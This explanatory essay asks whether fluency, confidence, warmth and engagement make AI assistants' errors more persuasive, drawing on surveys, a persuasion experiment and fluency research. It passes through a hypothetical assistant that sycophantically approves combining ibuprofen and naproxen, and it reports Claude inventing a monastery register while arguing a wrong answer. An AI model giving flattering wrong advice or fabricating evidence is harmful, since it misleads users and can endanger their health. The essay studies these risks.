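# Do the traits that make AI assistants helpful also make their errors persuasive?

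## Helpful assistants and believable errors

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are language models that developers have trained to respond to people's questions and requests in conversation. Users tend to like assistants that write fluently, sound sure, treat them kindly and hold their attention. Developers have good reason to supply these traits, since each can make a correct answer easier to follow and use. But the same traits may also make an assistant's errors more believable.

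Suppose a woman has been taking ibuprofen for back pain, but it keeps wearing off by evening. She has some naproxen at home and asks an assistant whether she can take both for the rest of the week. The assistant says that a week of back pain is exhausting and that she is sensible to check first, then tells her yes. It says the two drugs cover different parts of the day, because ibuprofen acts quickly and fades within about six hours, while naproxen lasts up to twelve. It advises her to take each with food and offers to make a timetable.

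The durations in that reply are about right, and taking the tablets with food is ordinary advice. But ibuprofen and naproxen are both non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), and taking them together raises the risk of stomach bleeding and kidney damage for little extra relief. The reply should have said no and perhaps mentioned paracetamol (acetaminophen), which works differently and which many people can take alongside an NSAID.

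A correct reply could have had exactly the same manner. The sympathy would have made it easier for her to ask a second question. A short, plain reason would have helped her remember why the two drugs don't mix, and a firm "no" would have been more likely to stop her than a paragraph of qualifications. The timetable would have covered ibuprofen and paracetamol, and she might well have used it. So she can't tell from the reply's manner that its content is wrong, and she won't be able to tell from how she feels that evening either, because her back will probably hurt less.

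### How an assistant is made

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

The first stage of training is pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. If x_t is the token at position t, training lowers the sum over the whole text of

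−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

Each term is close to zero when the model gave the actual next token a high probability and large when that probability was low.

This formula has no term for truth. Predicting text well does take a great deal of knowledge (a model that has absorbed some pharmacology will better predict the next line of a pharmacology textbook), so pretraining yields many correct answers. But if a misconception recurs often enough in the training text, predicting it lowers the sum too. When the training text contains little about a topic, such as a rare drug pairing or a minor historical figure, the model still has probabilities for the next token, so it still produces a sentence, with the same grammar and tone as sentences based on thousands of documents. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*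 that models generally state fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, which makes the errors hard to detect.

Stronger models make fewer such errors, and assistants with web search can look things up. Errors can still occur because a web page is wrong or because the question leaves out a fact the answer depends on, as when the woman with the bad back forgets to mention an old stomach ulcer.

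A pretrained model continues text, so it might follow a question about naproxen with five more questions, as a page from a health forum would. To get it to answer instead, the developer fine-tunes it on example conversations in which people, or now often other models, have written the kind of answer the developer wants. The model learns the format and manner of an assistant from these examples.

The next stage is preference training. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, human or automated raters choose the better one, and the developer adjusts the model toward the kind of answer the raters chose. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Raters respond to how an answer reads as well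 as to whether it is right. For mathematics and code, developers can also use rewards from a program that checks the result, but no such program exists for most advice about back pain.

### Three senses of "helpful"

A user might well give the naproxen reply five stars, and in one sense of "helpful" it would deserve them. People call an answer helpful when it is correct and usable, or when it leaves them better off. Developers often call an answer helpful when users rate it highly. An answer that meets one of these standards usually meets the others, which is presumably why people use the same word for all three.

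An answer can have almost any combination of these qualities, though. A correct account of how NSAIDs act on the kidney is no use to a reader who can't follow it. A man who asks for survival statistics the night before an operation may get accurate figures, understand them, and be worse off for having read them. Someone else benefits from a wrong explanation for a pain because it leads them to see a doctor, who finds the real problem. The woman with the naproxen is delighted with an answer that could put her in hospital.

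Ratings are by far the easiest of the three to collect, because a user can give a thumbs-up in a second. Judging correctness takes an expert or a reliable reference answer, and finding out whether someone is better off may take months of follow-up.

Users seem to distinguish between at least some of these senses. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center survey of US adults, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 47% of those who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% called it somewhat helpful, leaving 5% who found it little or no help. In an earlier Pew survey, covered by Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated chatbots extremely or very accurate on health, while nearly half found them very convenient and more than 40% said the information was easy to understand. The two surveys asked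 different questions at different times, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, many people seem to find chatbot health information helpful without thinking it especially accurate.

Neither survey checked whether the answers were right, and users' confidence that they can check for themselves is weak evidence that they were. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports a poll by the health policy research group KFF in which 56% of people who turn to chatbots for health information were confident that they could tell true information from false, and the woman with the naproxen could easily be one of them.

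### Changing a belief and changing a decision

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) say in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that an unreliable system can cause harm only to the extent that people adopt its conclusions or act on its advice. That seems right for an assistant that only talks. An assistant that can also send emails or change files can do harm without convincing anyone, but such cases raise different problems from the ones discussed here.

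Persuasion is a change of belief, which is separate from reliance, or following an assistant's advice in a decision. Overreliance is following that advice when it is wrong. "Uptake" is a broader term for a person's acceptance of a claim after receiving it, whether that shows up as a changed answer, belief or decision.

Either event can happen without the other. The woman might come to believe that the two drugs are safe together but not take the naproxen because it expired two years ago. A programmer with a deadline may paste in code that he half suspects is insecure. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a programmer accepts generated code with security holes despite having the expertise to do otherwise. They use it to explain why researchers define overreliance as a behavior, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. Trust makes reliance more likely, but people also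 rely on a system to save time or effort.

Jones and colleagues measure both how far a person's confidence moves toward the adviser's position and whether the person switches to it. On a question with two possible answers, one participant might go from 95% to 60% sure of her answer and keep it, while another goes from 52% to 48% and switches. A study that counted only switches would miss the first participant, although the assistant had far more effect on her.

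Ibrahim and colleagues identify three influences on whether people rely on an assistant: how likely the system seems to be right, how likely the person thinks she is to be right on her own, and what she stands to gain or lose. The way a model writes mainly affects the first. Expertise should help with the second, but it doesn't always protect people. They cite lawyers who submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented. Those citations could be checked, but when someone asks whether to leave a job or a marriage, there may be no agreed right answer to check against, which makes overreliance much harder to spot.

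People can rely on assistants too little as well as too much. Automation researchers have long recognised underreliance as a failure, in which people ignore a system that would have helped them. Someone who ignored every assistant would avoid overreliance but lose the benefit of every correct answer.

### How many people take advice from assistants

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. Some 24% use them daily, 42% use them to search for information, and 10% turn to them for emotional support or advice. People also read AI-generated answers without opening a chatbot, as 60% of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results.

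Roughly a fifth to a third of American adults use AI for health information or advice, depending on how the question is asked, and the share is rising. In the same Pew survey, from February 2026, 20% of adults said they used chatbots to get medical advice. When Kikuchi and colleagues offered a list of eight health-related reasons in June, 34% picked at least one. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% had done so in the past year. The later KFF poll that Guskin and Schreier describe found that 29% used AI for health information and advice at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024.

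Worldwide figures come mostly from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* classes 49% of messages, as of June 2025, as requests for information or advice. Use at work has since shifted toward having the assistant complete tasks, but OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that asking is still the largest category outside work and that practical guidance is still among the leading topics.

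Such averages hide a lot of variation. Practical guidance makes up 28.8% of ChatGPT use globally but only 14.7% of the Australian conversations behind *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Most use was personal in every country, and local needs included health and religion. Conversations that combine a personal disclosure with a concrete request had grown to a fifth or more of use. The question about naproxen would fit that description.

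All of these numbers count people who ask, and far less is known about how many then do what the assistant suggested. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 15% of US adults said they use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor, so their use at least informs a decision. Digital Health Insights (2026), writing about two polls on AI and health care, reports that 1 in 7 patients avoided a clinical visit after using AI. Some of them presumably didn't need the visit, but we can't tell from the figure how many did.

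### Four traits and two ways to do harm

The naproxen reply has all four traits that users value. Fluent writing is easy to read and understand, like the neat account of one drug for the morning and another for the night. Expressed confidence is the certainty an answer states or implies, regardless of how likely it is to be right. Here it is the unqualified "yes", used instead of "probably" or "ask a pharmacist". Warmth is language that signals care, friendliness and good intent toward the user, such as the remark that a week of back pain is exhausting. Attention capture is drawing and holding a user's attention through relevance, format, dialogue or prompts to continue, such as the offer of a timetable.

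Warmth is close to sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. If the assistant said yes because the woman was clearly hoping for a yes, it was being sycophantic. It could have been warm without sycophancy by saying no kindly.

A trait could do harm in two ways. It could make people more likely to accept what they read, including wrong answers. Or training a model to have the trait could make it wrong more often, even if no single answer became more convincing. These two effects need separate evidence. To test the first, a researcher can show people the same false claim in two styles and compare how many accept it. To test the second, a researcher can train a model toward the trait and count its mistakes before and after, which doesn't require human readers.

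## What it means for one trait to serve both truth and error

A confident tone helps someone when it gets her to act on good advice. The worry is that it would get her to act on bad advice too. As an argument about any of the four traits, the worry runs:

1. Users benefit from the trait when the assistant's answer is right.
2. The trait raises uptake whether or not the claim is true.
3. Assistants sometimes err, and users often can't tell when.
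4. Training can't supply the benefit without the harm.

If all four premises hold, a developer who adds the trait will also lead people to accept more false claims, and can reduce that effect only by giving up some of the trait. But each premise faces a serious objection, and a premise may hold for one trait but not another.

### Objections to the premises

The benefit of an answer may come mostly from its content rather than its manner. The woman with the bad back needs to learn that she shouldn't combine ibuprofen and naproxen, and a dry reply could teach her that. She might rate a warmer reply higher, but her rating wouldn't show that it helped her more. To support the premise, a researcher would have to change the manner of a correct answer, keep its content the same, and find that more people understood it or acted on it.

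Such an improvement is possible because people turn down a lot of good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on how people judge things like skin lesions and possible deepfakes with and without an AI's advice. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time.

The premise about uptake depends on a trait working equally on true and false claims, but clear writing might help readers catch mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and recovered from its mistakes 27.5% of the time. When people also saw a language model's explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Explanations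 by human experts, which participants found less clear, helped less on both measures.

An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning, yet the participants failed to correct more than half of the errors. A question about drug interactions depends on facts that most readers don't have. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.

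Users who can't spot an assistant's errors may not need to if the errors are rare enough. If an assistant is right 98% of the time on some subject, someone who accepts all its answers will be too. Someone who tries to reject the wrong answers will do worse if she rejects more right ones than wrong ones. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, note that people generally accept claims readily, which makes sense given that most of what they encounter is true.

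But rare errors may be harder to catch. In a three-round test described in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators checking chatbot answers for mistakes recognised fewer of them as the answers became more plausible and fluent. An assistant could therefore make fewer errors while each remaining one did more damage.

The claim that training can't separate benefit from harm is the boldest of the four, since a single working method would refute it. If current methods fail, that shows only that developers haven't managed it yet. In principle, a model could sound sure only when it was likely to be right, and its confidence would help people tell good answers from bad. The weaker claim that the usual training doesn't separate benefit from harm is easier to defend, and it would still matter to anyone using an assistant today.

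### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that likeable assistants mislead us could mean that likeability lowers the listener's acceptance threshold, so that it takes less to convince her of any claim, true or false.

They could also mean that training a model to have the trait makes it err more. Training for kind language adjusts the same internal numbers that determine the model's conclusions, so its conclusions may become kinder too.

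The claim could also mean that one training signal produces both the trait and the errors. If raters prefer answers that sound sure and answers that agree with them, preference training will give the model both habits, although neither causes the other.

Any of these could explain the reply about naproxen, but each would need a different fix. If the unqualified "yes" lowered the woman's threshold, a more hesitant reply might have protected her even if the answer was still wrong. If training for warmth pushed the model toward the answer she was hoping for, less of that training would have improved the answer. If raters had rewarded both the manner and the mistake, rewriting every reply in neutral prose would not remove the mistake, and the developer would have to change what the raters reward.

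If preference training makes a model both warmer and less accurate, the loss of accuracy could come from the training for warmth or from the rating signal that shaped both traits. A researcher could test this by training a model for warmth without ratings, using example replies that match accurate ones in everything but tone. If the model then makes more errors, the training for warmth is at fault.

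### Measuring discrimination and the threshold

If people accept more false claims from a confident assistant than from a hesitant one, they may have become worse at telling true claims from false ones, or they may be accepting more claims of both kinds. A researcher has to test true claims as well as false ones to distinguish these explanations.

Let H be the share of true claims that people accept and F the share of false claims that they accept. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, turns these two rates into two other numbers:

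d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

The theory assumes that each claim seems more or less plausible to a person, that true claims seem more plausible on average, and that she accepts any claim whose plausibility exceeds some cutoff. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average plausibility of true claims and that of false ones. It is zero if she can't tell them apart at all. The threshold, c, is how far the cutoff lies above the midpoint between the two averages. She leans toward accepting claims if c is negative and toward rejecting them if it is positive.

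*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) works through a case in which d′, the measure of sensitivity, is 2 and c, the measure of bias, is −0.5. A person with those values who was judging claims would accept 93% of the true ones and 31% of the false ones. If she moved her cutoff up to the midpoint, the figures would be 84% and 16%. She would believe about half as many falsehoods, but she would also reject more truths, and she would be no better at telling them apart. The paper also mentions research on juries, in which changing the definition of reasonable doubt altered how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent.

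Hubeny and colleagues applied the same formulas to news. They asked 274 Americans whether each of 80 political headlines was true. Participants accepted 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones. They were not very good at telling true headlines from false ones (average d′ = 0.52), and they were rather skeptical (average c = 0.38).

Discrimination and the threshold can change independently. *Re-examining the bad news game* summarises earlier results on Bad News, an online game meant to help players spot misinformation. In nearly all the experiments, players became more inclined to call headlines false but no better at telling which ones were. A researcher who counted only the false headlines that players believed would therefore have called the game a success. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports the opposite pattern,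 in which hurrying people lowered their discrimination (d′) from 1.44 to 1.17 but did not change their threshold.

### Claude against paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured how often people accepted true and false claims in a quiz with money at stake. For their preregistered first study, they recruited 1,242 Americans online, 888 as quiz takers and 354 as persuaders. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted with a partner, half with a human persuader and half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. These quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

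Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Some were trivia, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Some paired the right answer with a made-up one, such as whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilization lacked a written language. Others were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks than it was that day. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Persuaders knew which answer was right or, for forecasts, how things had gone over the previous two weeks. The persuader and quiz taker took turns writing, with at least two messages each, and the quiz taker had three minutes to answer.

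Everyone earned £5. Liu and colleagues added £10 bonuses for the 50 most persuasive humans and the 75 most accurate quiz takers, to encourage the persuaders to try hard and the quiz takers to answer carefully.

Liu and colleagues define compliance as how often quiz takers gave the answer their partner argued for. Overall, it was 67.52% with Claude and 59.91% with a human. When the partner argued for the right answer, compliance was 88.61% with Claude and 85.13% with a human. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, it was 45.67% with Claude and 35.36% with a human. Claude's lead was therefore 3.48 percentage points for right answers and 10.31 for wrong ones.

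Compliance includes answers people would have given anyway. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% right, so about 30% of their answers were wrong without any persuasion. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for wrong answers and to 62.4% when humans did. By that comparison, about two-thirds of the wrong answers people gave after Claude misled them would have been wrong without its arguments. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for right answers and to 78.0% when humans did.

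Claude argued for each side about half the time, so its help and its harm nearly cancelled out. People who worked with it got roughly 69% right overall, about the same as people who worked alone. But their average confidence in their answers was 78.9%, compared with 66.5% for those who worked alone.

The second study paired 374 quiz takers with DeepSeek v3, while another 185 worked alone. Questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. DeepSeek raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6% when it argued for right answers and cut it to 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones. Liu and colleagues didn't recruit new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with those from the first study on the question types both studies used. DeepSeek had no clear lead for right answers (91.89% against 89.75%) but a significant one for wrong answers (34.73% against 28.23%). This comparison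 is weaker than the one with Claude because they didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

Both models are old by now, and the human persuaders were amateurs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against experts in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. According to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, which quotes the paper, the study drew on 18,978 conversations, and the AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their own issues, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

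### How people grew wary

Quiz takers' compliance with Claude began about 13 percentage points higher than their compliance with human persuaders. It then fell by about 1 point per question, while compliance with the humans stayed level. Compliance with DeepSeek began about 7 points higher than with the humans and fell by 0.8 points per question. Most of the decline came from arguments for wrong answers. Compliance with Claude fell by 1.58 points per question when it argued for a wrong answer and did not fall significantly when it argued for a right one. So quiz takers became warier overall and also better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

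Liu and colleagues looked for moments when a quiz taker seemed to realize the persuader was wrong, staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. After such a moment, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, while compliance with human persuaders barely changed. It's not clear why, but believing the persuader was an AI probably isn't the reason, because about half of the people with a human partner thought they were talking to an AI, and they complied just as much as the rest.

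This supports the objection that users can learn when to distrust an assistant. But Claude argued for the wrong answer on half of the questions, many of them about things people already knew. An assistant that errs once in fifty answers gives its users far fewer chances to catch a mistake, and the woman with the naproxen knows too little about the subject to catch one.

### Was it Claude's conviction?

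Claude wrote an average of 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and its sentences were longer and harder to read. Liu and colleagues found that Claude also used more "maximizers", emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "totally", and that quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used more of them. They put five features of the chats into one statistical model: length, emotional tone, maximizers, milder intensifiers such as "very", and hedges such as "maybe". Only maximizers clearly helped explain Claude's lead, accounting for about 1.4 of its nearly 8 percentage points. Humans hedged about 40% more often than Claude, but hedging didn't predict compliance.

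The finding fits the confidence heuristic, people's tendency to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, but is weak evidence for it. Liu and colleagues planned this analysis after the fact and didn't vary the words experimentally, so maximizers may accompany something else that persuades people. DeepSeek used more of them than Claude and persuaded people less. The word list also leaves out "definitely", which appears repeatedly in the sample chats.

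The persuaders also differed in the evidence they offered. In one chat, Claude had to argue that Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. When the quiz taker asked for documents, Claude made up a monastery register that listed him as "Brother Luther". A human persuader with the same task offered no evidence. Invented evidence can persuade someone whatever its tone, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of confidence or any other trait. Claude was also lying on instruction, and an assistant that makes an honest mistake may argue for it differently.

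### Which moved more

For Claude's rates in the first study, z(0.8861) ≈ 1.21 and z(0.4567) ≈ −0.11, so the formulas give d′ = 1.21 + 0.11 = 1.32 and c = −(1.21 − 0.11)/2 = −0.55. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Persuader and questions | True claims accepted (H) | False claims accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, all questions | 88.61% | 45.67% | 1.32 | −0.55 |
| Paid humans, all questions | 85.13% | 35.36% | 1.42 | −0.33 |
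| Claude, no forecasts | 94.03% | 39.99% | 1.81 | −0.65 |
| DeepSeek, same questions | 91.89% | 34.73% | 1.79 | −0.50 |
| Paid humans, same questions | 89.75% | 28.23% | 1.84 | −0.35 |

Across all questions, discrimination (how well people told true claims from false ones) was 0.10 lower with Claude than with humans, and the threshold for accepting a claim was 0.22 lower. Without the forecasts, which had no known answer at the time, the gap in discrimination nearly disappears and the gap in the threshold grows to 0.30. The pattern is the same for DeepSeek. People seem to have accepted more of the models' claims, both true and false, while telling the two apart about as well as they did with humans.

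That may sound odd, since Claude's lead in percentage points was three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones. But compliance with right answers was already near its ceiling of 100%, and raising it from 85% to 89% is harder than making the same 4 pp gain near 50%. The z scale allows for this by stretching the percentage scale near its ends. On the z scale, Claude's lead was about 0.16 for right answers and 0.27 for wrong ones.

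The figures for d′ and c are rough because they come from rates pooled over everyone, whereas Hubeny and colleagues computed both measures for each person and then averaged. Pooling would have made little difference in their study (0.48 instead of 0.52 for d′, and 0.34 instead of 0.38 for c). But Liu and colleagues' quiz takers varied greatly in how often they followed Claude to a wrong answer, and each of them faced only about five such questions. The formulas also assume that plausibility follows a normal curve with the same spread for true and false claims. If it doesn't, a change in the threshold can look like a change in discrimination. A gap of 0.10 in d′ is therefore too small to support a firm conclusion.

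The ceiling also affects the questions. On twelve of them, over 90% of people who worked alone answered correctly. Without those twelve, Claude's lead for right answers falls to 2.71 percentage points and is no longer statistically significant, while its lead for wrong answers stays close to 10 points. The threshold still differs more than discrimination, but only slightly (0.18 against 0.14).

Jones and colleagues also compared humans and language models as persuaders. True claims had a significant advantage over false ones when humans argued for them, but not when language models did. That would suggest a larger drop in the advantage of true claims than Liu and colleagues' rates do.

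### When greater persuasiveness pays

Is it good or bad for people to have a more persuasive adviser? It depends on how often the adviser is right. Let p be the share of its advice that is right. Compared with a paid human, Claude gained 3.48 pp of compliance when it argued for the right answer and 10.31 pp when it argued for the wrong one. The gain and the loss balance when

3.48p = 10.31(1 − p),

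which gives p ≈ 0.75. If the advice is right more than about 75% of the time, the extra persuasiveness does more good than harm. Leaving out the forecasts puts the balance at 73%, and leaving out the very easy questions puts it at 78%. The comparison matters more than these choices do. Against having no adviser at all, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 pp or lowered it by 15.1 pp, and the balance is at about 55%.

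A simple calculation shows why the break-even point tends to lie above one half. Suppose the assistant is right a share p of the time, and people working alone are right a share q of the time. Suppose also that a trait persuades the same fraction g of those who would otherwise have disagreed, whether the claim is true or false. True advice then raises the share of correct answers by (1 − q)g, by persuading people who were wrong, while false advice lowers it by qg, by persuading people who were right. These effects balance when p(1 − q)g = (1 − p)qg, or p = q, so the trait helps if the assistant is right more often than the user would have been alone. In the quiz, q was about 70%.

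Berger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model. When an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, they make better decisions by taking more of its advice, even if they are poor at telling good advice from bad. In one of the paper's datasets, an AI with 87% accuracy advised people on whether hotel reviews were fake. People judging alone were right only 51% of the time, so those who got advice would have done better by following it more often.

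People in these datasets were reluctant to take the AI's advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its right answers 34% of the time and its wrong ones 20% of the time, so d′ was only about 0.4 and the threshold, c, was about 0.6. This positive threshold isn't comparable with the negative ones in the quiz because it excludes people who initially agreed with the AI. But it does suggest that a more persuasive manner could help people whose adviser gives only a label or a probability, as the AI in these datasets typically did.

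Both calculations give every answer equal weight. In the example of the two painkillers, believing a wrong "yes" could do far more harm than doubting a right one. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the break-even point against a paid human rises from 75% to about 94%. Users who know the subject also have less to gain from being persuaded, so an assistant could be too persuasive for a pharmacist but not persuasive enough for her customers.

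The calculations also assume that the assistant's accuracy stays the same, but training for a trait may change it. Suppose an assistant gives 10 wrong answers in every 100. People would accept about 3.5 of them at the rate quiz takers followed humans to wrong answers, and about 4.6 at the rate they followed Claude. If training for the persuasive manner also raised the number of wrong answers to 15, people would accept about 6.9 at Claude's rate.

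## Fluency and the feeling that a statement is true

Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which part of Claude's manner persuaded their quiz takers. Fluency is an obvious candidate, because every assistant has it and psychologists have reported since the 1970s that people are more likely to believe statements that feel easy to take in. But little of that research concerned good writing, and "fluency" has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

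In everyday speech, people call a text or its author fluent when the sentences are grammatical, the words come where a reader expects them, and each point follows from the one before. Language models learn to write this way in pretraining and rarely lose the ability.

Psychologists more often use "fluency" to mean processing fluency, which Reber and Unkelbach (2010) define in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* as the felt ease with which someone processes a stimulus. Well-formed prose usually increases this ease, but so do clear type, a familiar subject and having read the same sentence before. A grammatical clause in a pension contract may still feel very hard to process.

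Memory researchers also write about a fluency heuristic. In 1981 Larry Jacoby and Mark Dallas showed that people identify a partly hidden word more easily if they have recently seen it on a list. People can use that kind of ease to guess which of two things has the higher value on whatever they are judging, by choosing the one they recognise or recall faster. For example, someone asked which of two foreign cities is larger may pick the name they recognise sooner. Hertwig and colleagues (2008) tested this rule on cities, companies, musicians and athletes, and found that people's choices agreed with it in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the cases where it applied. For cities the guess is often right, since big ones appear in newspapers more often.

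All three could apply to the reply about naproxen. The prose was well formed, the woman probably read it easily, and she may have recognised "ibuprofen" faster than "naproxen" and guessed that more people take it. That guess has little to do with whether she believed the "yes". How easily she read the reply might have a lot to do with it, but the prose was only one possible source of that ease.

### Statements in color

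Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to believe a statement when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about half the time, as if guessing, and the clearer ones significantly more often.

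Clear statements seemed only slightly truer than faint ones. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put the effect at d = 0.13, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations between the two averages. If impressions of truth follow a normal curve, a clear statement picked at random would seem truer than a faint one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

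Later experiments have produced very different results. Silva and colleagues list an effect of 0.51 for an experiment by Hansen and colleagues (2008), in which people read a run of faint statements and then an unexpectedly clear one. They also list effects between 1.09 and 1.65 for Unkelbach (2007), though he had first trained people to connect contrast with truth or falsehood. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies and found that neither contrast nor a surprising change in contrast affected judgments of truth. People did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colors had changed how easy the statements were to read. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

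Rhyme comes closer to prose style, because it changes the wording. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which people were more likely to accept an aphorism that rhymed, such as "Birds of a feather flock together", than a version that didn't, such as "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". AI assistants rarely answer questions in rhyme, but the result suggests that wording can affect belief even when the meaning stays the same.

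### Hearing it again

Psychologists have far more evidence about repetition. In a 1977 experiment, Hasher and colleagues had people rate forty statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and some were false, such as a claim that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. At a later session, people heard twenty of the statements again, mixed with twenty new ones, and rated the repeated statements as more probably true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

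*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which often happens when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. After correction for this, the estimated effect was g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Hedges' g is d adjusted for small samples. Interpreted as before, this effect means a repeated statement would seem truer than a new one about 60% of the time.

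Repetition increased belief in false statements (0.33) about as much as in true ones (0.46), and the difference was not significant. So repetition seems mainly to make people more willing to accept statements as true, without making them clearly better or worse at telling true statements from false.

The effect depended heavily on what people did when they first saw a statement. It was 0.47 if they simply read the statement and 0.42 if they did an unrelated task with it. If they had to judge whether it was true, the effect fell to 0.10 and was no longer clearly different from zero. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. The notice under many chat windows that the assistant can make mistakes is a warning of this kind. Telling people that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average (−0.18), so they rated those statements as less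 true than new ones.

The 0.37 figure measures the effect of repetition on belief, not the effect of good prose. In these experiments the repeated statements were no better written than the new ones. People had just seen them before. An assistant can also repeat a claim, for instance in its first paragraph, in a summary and again the next day, and Ye and colleagues found no sign that the effect depends on using the same words each time. But a clumsy writer who repeated the claim as often could expect the same effect.

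### Is ease evidence of truth?

Reber and Unkelbach defend people who trust statements that feel easy. Let T mean that a statement is true and E that it feels easy to process. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an easy statement is true:

p(T | E) = p(E | T) p(T) / [p(E | T) p(T) + p(E | not T) p(not T)]

They consider only statements that a person has encountered before, and they assume that encountering a statement makes it equally easy to process whether it is true or false. Then p(E | T) and p(E | not T) are equal and cancel, so p(T | E), the probability that an easy statement is true, equals p(T). If most of the statements the person has encountered are true, an easy statement is more likely true than false.

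They also give reasons to think that most statements people encounter are true. People generally say what they believe. And because a fact such as the height of the Great Pyramid can be misstated in countless ways, people should come across the right figure more often than any particular wrong one, unless a specific mistake has caught on.

Reber and Unkelbach take their standard for a justified belief from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if a reliable process produces it. They count a process as reliable if it does better than chance. In their example, 90 of 100 easy statements are true, and a person calls 60% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones true. She is right about 54 true statements and 4 false ones, so she scores 58%. That is better than chance, but she would have scored 90% if she had called every statement true.

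Their simplified formula also makes ease uninformative. If true and false statements are equally easy, an easy statement is no more likely to be true than any other. The argument then supports believing most of what one hears, whether or not it feels easy. A reviewer of the paper showed how much depends on which statements one counts. Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 of all possible statements is true, and that a third of the true ones feel easy but only 1 in 1,000 of the false ones do. An easy statement is then 250 times as likely to be true as a random one, but its chance of being true is still only about 25%.

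Ease is evidence that a statement is true, then, only if true statements feel easy more often than false ones. In a made-up example, 70 of 100 statements are true, and 60% of the true ones feel easy, compared with 40% of the false ones.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| False | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

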